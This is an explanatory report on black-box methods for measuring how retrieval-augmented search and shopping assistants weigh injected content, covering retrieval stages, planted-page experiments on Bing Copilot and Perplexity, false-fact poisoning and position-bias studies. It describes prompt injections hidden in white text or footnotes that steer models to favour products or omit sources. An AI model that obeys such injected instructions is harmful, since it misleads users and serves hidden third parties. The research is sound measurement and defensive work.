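# Black-box methods for measuring how retrieval pipelines weigh injected content

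## How a retrieval pipeline works and what an outsider can observe

A retrieval pipeline searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question and gives some of it to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. AI search engines, shopping assistants and tools that answer questions about a company's files use it because it lets a model draw on text that was not in its training data or has changed since. It also gives whoever writes the documents some influence over the answer. For example, a seller can praise a product in its listing, and an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page for the model to drop its task and recommend a particular item, which is called prompt injection. "Injected content" is any text that an outside party has placed in a document to influence the pipeline's output.

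People outside the company that runs a pipeline can rarely look inside it to see how much weight it gives injected text, but they can send queries and read the answers. Black-box methods need only this access. The tester makes one controlled change, called a probe, such as rewording a document or moving it within a list, then sends the same query again and compares the answers. How much a probe reveals depends on what the pipeline does between the query and the answer.

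### From query to recommendation

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a shopping assistant small enough to follow by hand. Its documents are product listings from a public Amazon data set, each with a title and some bullet points. A shopper's query passes through three stages.

The retriever scores every listing in the collection against the query and ranks them, and the top ten go on to the next stage. Yin and colleagues tried two kinds of retriever. BM25, a long-established formula, scores a listing by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then picks the listings whose vectors are closest to the query's. Systems usually retrieve long documents in pieces. *When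 Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the system cuts each document into chunks, stores a vector for each chunk and returns the chunks closest to the query. The system may therefore return only part of a page.

The reranker reorders the ten candidates using the query. In this assistant it is a language model, Qwen3-8B, which receives the query and all ten listings in one prompt. The top five then go on to the next step. The reranker can weigh candidates more finely than the retriever, but it costs far more to run. Microsoft's Azure AI Search service has a similar two-step ranking, and Microsoft cites time and money as the reason for reranking only the results of the earlier step.

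The generator, which is Qwen3-8B again with a different prompt, reads the query and the five remaining listings and writes three product recommendations.

Suppose a shopper asks for a quiet kettle and one seller offers a suitable model. If the listing uses the phrase "low-noise boiling" and the retriever is BM25, ten other listings may match the query's words better, so the seller's listing ranks eleventh and never reaches the later stages. Alternatively, the retriever may rank it fourth, but the reranker moves it down to seventh, too low for the generator to read. Or the generator may read it and recommend three other kettles. In all three cases, the shopper sees three recommendations that don't include the seller's product. Only the last case involves exposure, which means the document is among those the generator reads.

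Commercial pipelines have more steps that can drop text or change the query. According to a version of Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* from about 2024, 50 results reach the reranker. The service trims each document to 2,000 tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) and condenses it to a summary of at most 256 tokens, which the reranker scores. The summary of a long document can therefore omit the sentence a tester cares about. OpenAI describes a version of its file-search tool that rewrites the user's query, splits a complex one into several searches, reranks the results and by default adds at most 20 chunks of 800 tokens to the model's prompt. According to AWS, the model in Amazon's cloud service can reformulate its query after seeing the first results and search again. The retriever may therefore score a different query from the one the tester typed, and changing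 one word of the typed query may change several searches.

A document's place in a list, as well as its text, can affect how a pipeline stage treats it. A language model reads ten listings as one stretch of text, so one has to come first and another last. A document's input position is its place in the list that a given stage reads, and it usually differs from stage to stage. The seller's kettle might be fourth in the reranker's input and, if the reranker ranks it highest, first in the generator's. Position bias is a stage's tendency to treat the same document differently depending on its input position. The reranker and the generator can each have a position bias, and the two biases can differ.

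### How outside text enters, and who wants to know what it does

Amazon says its shopping assistant, called Rufus until May 13, 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and information from the web. Much of that text comes from sellers, customers and web publishers, some of whom gain when the assistant recommends one product over another. By Amazon's count, Rufus helped over 300 million customers in 2025. ChatGPT's lists of merchants rely on product data that, according to OpenAI, comes from third-party providers or the merchants themselves. Text written by outsiders can also enter a pipeline through uploaded files. OpenAI's *File search* describes a tool that lets a model search previously uploaded files, and the person who uploads a contract or a job application often did not write it.

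An operator who knows how much injected text counts, and at which stage, can decide where to put a defence. A filter on the generator's prompt is of little use against a seller whose edits work by getting a listing retrieved more often. Auditors want to know whether a service treats sellers and publishers evenly when their material is equally good. This matters because publishers already rewrite their pages to appear in AI-written answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Security researchers need to know whether an attack that succeeds when they hand the document straight to the model still succeeds when the pipeline has to find that document first. Yin and colleagues point out that the strongest attacks in earlier studies, with reported success rates of around 80 percent, were tested by handing the document straight to the model.

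### What an outsider can see and change

With black-box access, an outsider can send queries and read outputs but can't see the model's weights, the scores the stages assign or the lists passed between them. The output is an answer, often with citations. With partial access, the outsider can also see some intermediate record, such as the list of documents the search returned.

Several companies now sell developers partial access to their retrieval pipelines. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a tool that returns inline citations and usually the search queries the model issued. Developers can also request a list of sources, which is often longer than the list of citations. Google Cloud documents similar fields for queries and retrieved sources, and a sample response from Google links each segment of the answer to the sources that support it. OpenAI's file-search tool omits its search results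 from the response unless the developer requests them. A developer may therefore have partial access to a pipeline that is a black box to someone using the chat window.

A source list gives only partial evidence of what the generator read. OpenAI describes its list both as the addresses "retrieved" during a search and as those the model "consulted", but in a pipeline with a reranker these could be different lists. A page's address also does not show which passage the generator read. Citations require similar caution as evidence of what the model used. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) treats a citation as visible credit and does not claim that the model relied on the page. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) separately measures whether an answer engine cites a page and how much of the page's language, evidence or structure appears in the answer.

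The query is the easiest input for a tester to change, since anyone can reword it. Whoever controls a document can change its text or remove it. Testers can sometimes exclude a page they don't own. For example, OpenAI's web-search tool accepts a list of up to 100 domains to block, so a developer can ask the same question with and without a given site, though this removes every page on that site. Order is the hardest to change, because a live service's ranking determines each document's position and outsiders can't simply assign it. Testers who want to vary order usually build their own pipeline, or record a search and replay it with two documents exchanged. Exchanging two documents while leaving the others in place is called a position swap.

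### Four meanings of "weight"

"How much weight does a pipeline give a document?" can mean at least four different questions. The questions below use the example of the shop assistant, which passes on five of its ten candidate listings. "Outcome" is the number the tester computes from the answer, for instance 1 if the answer makes a certain claim and 0 if it does not.

| Quantity | Definition | What a tester needs |
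|---|---|---|
| Chance of retrieval | Probability that the retriever places the document in its top ten | A record of the retrieved list |
| Chance of exposure | Probability that the document is among the five that the generator reads | A record of the generator's input |
| Removal effect | Average outcome with the document in place, minus average outcome without it | Answers, and control over the document's presence |
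| Position effect | Average outcome with the document at one input position, minus average outcome with it at another | Answers, and control over the order at a given stage |

A listing can score high on one of these quantities and low on another. Suppose the retriever returns a kettle listing for 90 of 100 queries and the reranker passes it on for 30. Its chance of retrieval is 0.9 and its chance of exposure is 0.3, so a seller who knows only the first number will overestimate the listing's reach. Now suppose the listing is in the generator's prompt and advises monthly descaling, as do the other four listings there. Removing it may not change what the answer says about descaling, in which case its removal effect on that outcome is close to zero. A listing that is the only one to contain a particular safety warning could have a large removal effect but no position effect, if the generator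 repeats the warning wherever the listing appears in the prompt.

Testers also need to define effects carefully. If the outcome is whether the assistant recommends the listed kettle, removing the listing will nearly always reduce it to zero, so the tester learns little. A better outcome is whether the answer makes a claim that other sources could also support, or whether it recommends a rival product. Removing a document from a running pipeline moves the retriever's eleventh candidate into the top ten, so the tester compares the document with its replacement rather than with an empty place. A position swap moves two documents, so any change in the answer may be partly due to the second document's move.

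### Observing and intervening

The easiest way to estimate the effect of position would be to collect many answers and compare how often the engine cites high-ranked and low-ranked documents. Selvam and Ghosh collected such data by giving 130 everyday questions to an agent, a language model that issues its own web searches, and archiving the searches and answer for each of the 129 questions it completed. The agent cited 85.1 percent of the documents that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8 percent of those that first appeared at rank 5, a gap of 42.3 percentage points.

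That gap confounds rank with relevance, because a search engine tries to put the most relevant pages first, and a relevant page is more likely to be cited wherever it appears. The agent also wrote the queries that produced the rankings. To separate position from relevance, Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of documents from the same search that supported the same fact, swapped their positions, kept the rest of the record fixed and had the model write the answer again. The higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 points in the main experiment and by 0.0 points in a held-out check.

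The two kinds of number are not directly comparable, as Selvam and Ghosh warn. The gap is calculated from all the documents in the archive and the swap effect from selected pairs, and a swap does not generally move a document from rank 5 to rank 1. Subtracting 7.9 from 42.3 therefore does not give the effect of relevance. Still, most of the observed gap did not reappear when the documents were held constant, which is good reason to distrust a position effect based on correlation alone.

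Zhang and colleagues apply the same caution to page design. They analysed more than 21,000 citations from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, and they sort possible claims from the data into direct counts, contrasts between groups, proposed mechanisms and causal advice. They present only the counts and contrasts as findings. Pages that strongly shaped the answer tended to be more modular, but the data cannot show whether headings cause an engine to use a page or whether careful editors produce both good pages and more headings. They recommend testing this by rewriting pages at random and querying the platforms repeatedly. A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a difference between single answers from before and after a rewrite may be due to chance.

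A controlled change can show an effect but may not show where in the pipeline it arose. If a tester edits a listing and indexes it again (an end-to-end test), the retriever, the reranker and the generator can all respond to the edit. If the tester alters only the text already on its way to the generator (a frozen-context test), then, as Kim and colleagues note, any change in behaviour comes from the generator, but the test doesn't show whether the edited listing would have reached the generator.

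## Planted web pages in Bing Copilot and Perplexity

An outsider can't choose which pages a live search engine returns, but can write new pages and ask the engine about them. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) did this with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant built on Bing search, and Perplexity, an AI search engine that let paying users choose which language model wrote the answer. This early test of deployed pipelines gives good evidence that injected text can change what such a service recommends, but much less evidence about how often that text would reach the model in ordinary use.

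### Pages about invented products

The ETH Zurich researchers put 50 dummy pages on their laboratory's domain, spylab.ai. The pages advertised cameras and books that don't exist and carried stories from made-up news outlets. They also hid a prompt injection in tiny white type on some pages, instructing the model to favour one product or outlet. The model had no earlier knowledge of the fictitious products, so any preference had to come from the pages or the request.

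New pages like these rank too low to appear in an ordinary search for cameras, so the researchers wrote requests that named several products, pointed the engine to spylab.ai for the fictitious ones, and asked for a recommendation.

Since the answers are free text, the researchers needed rules for scoring them, and they used three:

- The first counts citations. It works well for detecting that an answer ignored a page, but Copilot often cited every page once in an opening summary before it recommended anything.
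- The second looks for product names, usually after removing any list from the answer, because the lists tended to be summaries.
- The third looks for a sentence in which the engine says that it recommends a product, and falls back on citations if it finds none.

These rules give different numbers for the same answers, so rates measured under different rules aren't comparable. In the camera tests, the keyword count was always higher than the citation count, because Copilot sometimes discussed a product without citing its page. Nestaas and colleagues checked hundreds of answers by hand and judged the rules accurate enough for their claims.

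### How much the injection changed recommendations

In the main camera test, Copilot recommended a fictitious camera in 34.0 percent of answers when the camera's page had no injection and in 59.4 percent when the page had one. It recommended real cameras, from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, in 57.9 percent of answers. One answer can recommend several cameras, so the rates need not add up to 100 percent.

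The 34.0 percent is probably the rate for a clean page that was competing with three injected ones, so the gap of 25.4 percentage points may not isolate the effect of adding an injection to a page. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in the conference version under the same title, label the two rates "before attack" and "after attack", which suggests that only the injection changed. But the sample request in the appendix names three real cameras and four fictitious ones, and the experiment that matches it used three injected pages and one clean page alongside the real products. Some of the injections told the model to mention no other product, which could have lowered the clean page's rate.

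A simpler test shows that an injection can lower a rival's recommendation rate. When the researchers offered Copilot two similar fictitious cameras, it always recommended both. After they added an injection to one camera's page, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. The injected camera's rate was already 100%, so the difference came from a fall in the rival's rate. The 25.4 points may likewise combine a gain for the injected pages with a loss for the clean one.

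The influence of an injected page also depended on how many other pages contained injections. With four competing listings, a page usually did better with an injection than without, but all of them lost recommendations as injections became common. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models available through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages contained them. Results also varied with the wording of the request. The injected camera was the only product in the answer 36 percent of the time with one wording, and 0 to 9 percent with others. A single rate for the effect of an injection therefore applies only to the request and the set of neighbouring pages tested.

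### Where the injected page stood in the list

For their position experiment, Nestaas and colleagues put the injection on a different page from the ones it promoted. They created several news sites, including one called the Nachmittag Post, and used another page to carry an injection telling the model to use only the Post's stories. They counted the attack as successful if Copilot cited only those stories. This design lets researchers change the injected page's position without changing the text of the promoted pages.

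The attack succeeded at most 25 percent of the time, and it succeeded most often when the injected page was the last of the four that Copilot read. Injections that promoted the product on their own page succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time on Bing. In 80 percent of the successful news attacks, Copilot did not cite the page with the injection, so a tester who inspected only the cited pages would have missed the cause.

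The appendix shows a more complicated pattern. On Bing, the two middle positions did worst, whether the injection promoted the Post or told the model to leave it out. The middle positions also seemed weaker when the target was a single news story, although success rates there were close to those of the direct product attacks. On Perplexity, where the researchers used invented booksellers and three models, the pattern varied by model. The last position was never the worst, but not always the best. These results suggest position bias, which controlled pipelines can isolate better.

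The position results are weaker evidence than a position swap because the researchers don't state, in either version of the paper, whether they set the order of the pages, randomised it or only recorded it. The reported position is the injected page's index in the array of results that Copilot received. The researchers could see some details of Copilot's searches through Sydney.py, an open-source program. They also report positions for Perplexity but don't describe having a similar view of its results.

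At the time, Bing returned the dummy pages in a format that allowed one page per search and about 400 characters of text, so Copilot had to search for each page separately. It may have run the searches in the order the request named the stories. If so, the researchers could control the order by rearranging the request, but the last page in the model's input would also have been the last one the user mentioned. If they only recorded the order, whatever made Copilot search for a page last might also have affected how it used that page. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that input position alone caused the difference.

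The number of answers collected for each position is also missing. If there were 20, a success rate of 25 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 47 percent, so many differences between positions could be due to chance. With 200 answers, the interval would run from about 20 to 31 percent.

In a separate exercise, Nestaas and colleagues compared the order in which Copilot read pages in ordinary searches with Bing's ranking of those pages. They asked Copilot about popular people, films, recipes, stadiums and news topics from Google's 2023 search trends. For most queries, Copilot searched for the same terms and found the same pages. The two orders had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page that Bing ranked below tenth.

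The correlation means that a page's position in Copilot's input mostly followed its search rank, so comparing early and late pages in ordinary answers would again mix the effects of position and relevance. The second finding means that a person who checks only the first ten Bing results will often miss a page the model has read.

### What naming the domain leaves out

By naming spylab.ai in the request, the researchers bypassed most of the competition that a page would normally face. Their results therefore concern what happens after retrieval, once the generator has the page. The effect on ordinary users also depends on how often the page gets that far:

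average effect = chance of exposure × average effect when exposed

If a page has no effect when the generator doesn't read it, an injection's average effect is the fraction of queries for which the generator reads the page, multiplied by the effect when it does. Suppose an injection raises a camera's recommendation rate by 25 percentage points when the generator reads the page, but the generator reads it in only 1 of every 100 ordinary camera queries. The average gain is then 0.25 percentage points. The dummy-page experiments estimate the effect when the page is read, but not how often the generator would read it in ordinary use.

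Even the second factor may differ for ordinary queries. A user who names a product and a website has shown an interest in them, and the model may weigh those pages more heavily for that reason. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge that real users are unlikely to phrase requests this way, and they don't study how to get a page retrieved.

However, they ran a test without naming a page. Their laboratory's main website and GitHub page both appeared in the top five results of a search for the laboratory's domain name. They added an injection to a footnote on the GitHub page, telling the model to call that page the most reliable source on the laboratory and to leave out the main site. Then they asked for information about the laboratory. On Perplexity, they ran ten trials with each of three models and scored only the runs in which the model read the GitHub page.

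| Model on Perplexity | Runs that read the GitHub page | Of those, answers with the planted sentence | Of those, answers that never cited the main site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's default model | 8 of 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 10 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 10 | 8 | 8 |

The planted sentence is a good outcome to measure because no answer would contain it by accident. It appeared in all 23 answers given after a system read the page. The researchers judged that Bing Copilot made the same claim in other words in all five of its trials. The effect can therefore occur without the user naming a page.

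The sample is small, though, and eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 63 percent. The test also covered only one topic, on which few pages compete and the injected page already ranked near the top, so we can't infer from it how often an injected page would reach the generator for a query about cameras.

The missing citations are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the Perplexity models cited the main site before the injection, and Copilot normally didn't cite it for this query. Claude 3 Opus cited the main site in five answers, but in four of them it warned the user not to trust the site. Counting citations alone would have recorded those four as attention to the main site and missed the injection's effect.

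### Testing on a service that other people use

Planting text on the web to test a live search engine may mislead the engine's other users. Nestaas and colleagues limited that risk by using invented products on their own domain, which ranked so low that the pages appeared only when someone searched for the domain. None of the pages accused a real company of anything. The GitHub test carried more risk because other people who asked about the laboratory during the test could have received the planted sentence, though only the laboratory's own reputation was at stake.

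The study's main gap, which results from this caution, is that it doesn't measure how often outsiders would see a planted page. Measuring exposure for common queries would have meant getting test pages into other people's search results, and the researchers decided against that.

The researchers told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024 and waited 90 days before publishing. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and, according to the conference version, changed Bing to mitigate the attacks. The Copilot figures therefore describe the system as it was in early 2024, and nobody can rerun the experiment on that system. Bing had already changed once during the study. From April 11, 2024, Copilot received the dummy pages in a format that allowed several pages per search and thousands of characters for each. The researchers then had less control over which injections Copilot received,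 and their code stopped giving the same results.

### Later tests on deployed engines

In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT and Perplexity without restricting the search to a domain. They planted documents containing false facts rather than instructions, then asked five questions about each subject. They told the engine to compare its sources and prioritize reliable ones. Some subjects were fictional people, for whom the researchers had also written the original, "accurate" documents. Others were rare species, which independent pages already covered.

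| Subject and engine | Cases in which the engine retrieved a planted document | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional people, ChatGPT | 99% | 100% to 5% |
| Fictional people, Perplexity | 99% | 100% to 35% |
| Rare species, ChatGPT | 20% | 100% to 85% |
| Rare species, Perplexity | 40% | 100% to 85% |

For rare species, accuracy fell by 15 points on both engines, but ChatGPT retrieved the planted documents in 20% of cases and Perplexity in 40%. If the documents had no effect unless retrieved, accuracy in the cases where they were retrieved fell by 75 points on ChatGPT (15 divided by 0.20) and 37.5 points on Perplexity (15 divided by 0.40). Someone who saw only the answers would have rated the two engines as equally vulnerable. The test was small, so the exact figures are unreliable. The engines could also have retrieved the documents more often than reported, because a chat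 window may not list every document that the model read.

Choi and colleagues took a greater risk of misinforming people than the ETH group did. They created fake accounts and published false claims on public sites, including Wikipedia and LinkedIn, where people could read them without using an AI search engine. In their ethics statement, they promise to remove the documents after the paper's submission but don't mention warning OpenAI or Perplexity.

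Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, measured exposure on a larger scale. They collected 1,000 pairs of a query and a website that had appeared in Google's top 50 results and had used a prohibited trick, such as stuffing the page with keywords. They sent each query three times to nine AI search systems. On average, the systems ran no search for 15.7 percent of the queries. When they did search, the site was missing from the results 98.2 percent of the time, and the final references omitted 85.2 percent of the sites that remained. At these rates, of 1,000 attempts, about 843 would reach the search stage, 15 would appear in the results and 2 would be cited.

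These rates reflect more than resistance to planted pages. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8 percent of the queries, in most cases because it took the query for a statement. The choice of sites also favoured a low rate, since each was sampled because Google had returned it for a particular wording. When Chen and colleagues sent the AI systems' rewritten queries to Google, it failed to return the original site 98.16 percent of the time, so rewording a query can defeat a trick that depends on exact wording even if the system has no defence against it.

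In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the dummy-page method with 450 websites in nine groups of 50, and again restricted the search to a domain they controlled. Seven groups each tried a different technique, an eighth used an older search trick, and the ninth had no manipulation. The researchers labelled the sites as tests, took them offline afterwards and reported their findings to the major vendors.

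Chen and colleagues report each group's share of all successful appearances on an engine. With nine equal groups, a technique that made no difference would have a share of about 11 percent. However, a share can rise because the other groups did worse, and it doesn't show how often the engine recommended any of the sites. The 2024 models they used for ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the addresses. They also left out prompt injection, so their experiment can't confirm or overturn the 2024 camera and news results.

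## How much position counts beside content: experiments with shuffled documents

Nestaas and colleagues saw Copilot respond differently to an injected page depending on where it appeared in the input, but they may not have controlled the order, so they couldn't show that position was the cause. Researchers who assemble the generator's prompt themselves can shuffle the documents. Over many prompts, each document then appears in every position about equally often, and the most relevant documents no longer tend to come first.

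### Separating a product's name, text and position

A language model may recommend a product first because it knows the brand from its training, because the product's page is persuasive, or because that page came early in the prompt. On real web pages, a brand always comes with its own text. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands of each of 50 kinds of product, such as blenders and tablets. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to feature each of the other seven products of its kind, changing the brand and model names but keeping the rest of the text.

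For each kind of product, the researchers built 80 prompts. Every prompt contained all eight products and all eight source texts, paired at random and in random order, so Samsung's tablet might appear third with the text from a rival's page. The researchers instructed the model to recommend all eight products, best first.

The researchers gave each product a ranking score based on the order in which the answer mentioned it. With n products, the i-th product mentioned scores n − i + 1, and any product the answer omits scores 0. With eight products, the first one mentioned scores 8 and the eighth scores 1.

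To see how strongly name, text and position each affected these scores, Pfrommer and colleagues used the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. In this invented example, a tester records the scores of two brands, A and B, over four answers:

| Answer | Brand in first position | Its score | Brand in last position | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
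| 1 | A | 8 | B | 4 |
| 2 | A | 7 | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | 7 | A | 4 |
| 4 | B | 6 | A | 2 |

Grouped by position, the scores average 7 and 3, and the overall average is 5. Both group averages are 2 away from the overall average, so across the eight scores the variation between groups is 8 × 2² = 32. The tester divides that by the number of groups minus one, which is 1. Within the groups, the squared distances of the scores from their group's average add up to 6. The tester divides that by the number of scores minus the number of groups, also 6, and gets 1. F is the first result divided by the second, 32 ÷ 1 = 32. Grouped by brand, the scores average 5.25 and 4.75, and the same calculation gives an F of about 0.08. Chance alone produces values around 1, so in this example position matters and brand does not.

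F rises with the number of answers collected, so it doesn't measure how many places a product gains or loses. If the tester collected the same four answers ten times, F for position would rise to 416, although the averages would still be 7 and 3. F values are comparable in this study because every kind of product had the same number of prompts. Each F also counts the effects of the other factors as variation within groups. A model with a strong position bias will therefore get lower F values for name and text, even if they affect its rankings as much as they affect another model's.

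### What the models weighed

Pfrommer and colleagues tested four models current in early 2024, and all four favoured products listed early in the prompt. The bias was strongest in Mixtral 8x22, an open model, whose median F-statistic for position was about 127 across the 50 kinds of product. If every answer ranked all eight products, that means position accounted for about 58 percent of the variance in Mixtral's scores.

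GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on product names and very little on the page text. Llama 3 70B's rankings also depended on names, but the text affected them more than it did the other models' rankings. The balance also varied by kind of product. The text made little difference to the ranking for some kinds, and the name made little difference for others. The text still had some effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which ranked Samsung's tablet high with every text except the one from a brand called Chuwi, and ranked nearly every tablet low when it was paired with Chuwi's text.

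The design may exaggerate the influence of names, because the prompt gave each product's name before its text and listed all the names again at the end. It may also exaggerate the influence of position, because a model that has to mention all eight products can go through them in the order given, whereas a shopping assistant that recommends only three has to choose among them.

The researchers then added a prompt injection to the page of the lowest-ranked product of each kind. The product's average score rose by 3.4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.1 with Mixtral, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo had hardly responded to differences between ordinary pages, yet the injection moved a product up five places on average. A tester therefore can't infer how a model will respond to injected instructions from how it responds to ordinary text. The test favoured the injection, because the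 lowest-ranked products had the most room to rise and the researchers had searched for wordings that scored well.

In those tests, the model received the page text directly. To test a commercial service, Pfrommer and colleagues put the original and altered pages on a web server and gave the addresses to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could open web pages. They used random strings as page names so that the addresses wouldn't reveal the brands. With injections developed on GPT-4 Turbo, the promoted products' scores rose by 2.9 on average, or 54 percent of the distance to the top score. The injected text therefore still had an effect after Perplexity's software fetched and processed the page. The smaller gain doesn't show that Perplexity was more resistant, because the researchers hadn't tuned the injections to Sonar and the promoted products weren't always the ones it ranked lowest.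 As in the spylab.ai experiments, the request named the pages, so the test doesn't measure how likely the model is to encounter such pages.

Pfrommer and colleagues also tried three blender pages in Perplexity's public search tool. The tool seemed to favour pages named early in the request, so the researchers rotated the order until each page had taken each place. They call this test anecdotal, but rotation balances position with few prompts, which helps when a tester can't run hundreds.

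### One useful document among many useless ones

Most research on position bias measures whether the model answers a factual question correctly. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models a question along with one document that contained the answer and many that didn't, and varied where the answer document appeared in the prompt. Accuracy was lower when it was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end, a pattern they named "lost in the middle".

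*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, includes an agent's rerun of this experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rerun used 20 positions, with 200 prompts for each. The model's answer exactly matched an accepted one 53.4 percent of the time when the useful document was in the first five positions, 42.7 percent when it was in the middle and 45.1 percent when it was in the last five. The difference between the middle and the end could be due to chance, so the rerun confirms only the advantage of the beginning.

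The shape of the bias depends on the model and on the other documents. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested four models with three kinds of unhelpful document and found that the bias changed with the kind and number of those documents and wasn't limited to the middle. Order still affects recent models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) describes tests in which models processed many items in one prompt. Accuracy was generally highest when items with the most common label came first, and over half of the models did worst when those items were in the middle.

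Other tests have found no position bias. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports how much each document contributed to a model's answer. When the documents were in ranked order, every model gave the most weight to the early ones. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the weight spread evenly across positions. The ranked-order result alone would have looked like position bias, much like the citation gap by rank in Selvam and Ghosh's archive. The researchers suggest that they found no bias because their prompts were short enough for the models to take in completely.

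### Position in ordinary search results

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* that one useful passage among irrelevant ones is an artificial case. A real retriever may return several useful passages or none, along with what they call distracting passages, which look relevant but lack the answer.

The researchers measured how distracting a passage is by showing a model only that passage and the question, and telling it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability that the model declines. They called a passage a hard distractor if its effect was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2.

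The questions came from three public sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA), and the passages came from Wikipedia. The retriever was either BM25 or BGE, a dense retriever, and each was tested with and without a reranker that reordered its first 25 results. Four open models wrote the answers: Qwen 2.5 7B and three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which passages contained the answer and which answers were correct.

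The first experiment used five passages, exactly one of them useful. This table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen answered correctly:

| Other passages in the prompt | Useful passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| A hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| A hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

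In one test, content affected accuracy more than position did. Moving the useful passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points when the other passages were weak distractors. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Moving the hard distractor from third to fifth place had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 2.3 points in two of the three comparable cases and raising it by 0.8 points in the other.

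Cuconasu and colleagues also moved a hard distractor through ten positions in prompts that didn't contain the answer. Qwen gave an answer anyway 36 to 44 percent of the time when the distractor was near the beginning or end, and 28 to 34 percent when it was in the middle. Misleading passages were more harmful in the same positions where useful passages were more helpful.

Hard distractors were common in real search results. The appendix to the preprint, *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), gives the percentage of questions with at least one in the top ten:

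| Retrieval pipeline | Questions with a hard distractor in the top ten |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.5% |
| BM25 with reranker | 59.6% |
| BGE | 62.8% |
| BGE with reranker | 65.5% |

The pipelines that found more useful passages also returned more hard distractors, probably because a passage that closely matches a question can still lack the answer. The rate of hard distractors also depended on the questions. With BGE and the reranker, it was 76 percent for Natural Questions and PopQA but 45 percent for TriviaQA.

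In the last experiment, Cuconasu and colleagues gave the generator real search results in five different orders. Two of the orders used what they had learned about favoured positions. One put the highest-ranked passages, which were the likeliest to be useful, where useful passages had helped most. The other put them where distractors had done the least harm, because hard distractors also tended to rank high. These are the percentages of correct answers with the top five passages from BGE and the reranker:

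| Order of the passages | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | 68.5 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Reversed ranking | 71.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Arranged to help useful passages | 71.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Arranged to limit distractors | 70.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

With ten passages, one order differed significantly from random shuffling. For Qwen with BGE and no reranker, the order meant to help useful passages scored 71.0 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for random shuffling. No order differed significantly at the other prompt length. The researchers made 56 such comparisons across both lengths, and about three would come out significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

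### Why reordering made so little difference

Cuconasu and colleagues' explanation is that a favoured position increases the influence of whichever passage occupies it. Suppose that putting the top-ranked passage in a favoured position raises accuracy by 4 points when the passage is useful and lowers it by 8 when the passage is a hard distractor. If the top-ranked passage is useful for 60 percent of questions and a hard distractor for 30 percent, the average gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 0, even though the position affects 90 percent of the questions.

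This account fits the controlled experiments, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They could have compared questions with and without a hard distractor in their search results. If they are right, the order that favours useful passages should beat random shuffling on the questions without one.

Other explanations are possible. When several passages contain the answer, moving one may not matter. A model may also know the answer already. Llama 70B correctly answered an average of 72 percent of the questions in the three sets without any documents, according to the preprint's appendix, and about 74 percent with them. Since the passages added so little, their order could hardly make much difference. Qwen is a better test because it scored only 44 percent without documents. PopQA asks about obscure subjects that models are less likely to remember, and on those questions the smaller models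 were more sensitive to the useful passage's position.

*Rank4Gen* (2026), by contrast, reports that performance varied substantially when its researchers tried every order of a set of documents that were all relevant. A set that worked well for one generator could also work poorly for another. Trying every order will turn up good and bad ones partly by luck. The two studies don't contradict each other, though. Cuconasu and colleagues found that no general rule for ordering passages beat shuffling, but the best order could still differ from one question to the next.

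### How many queries a position test needs

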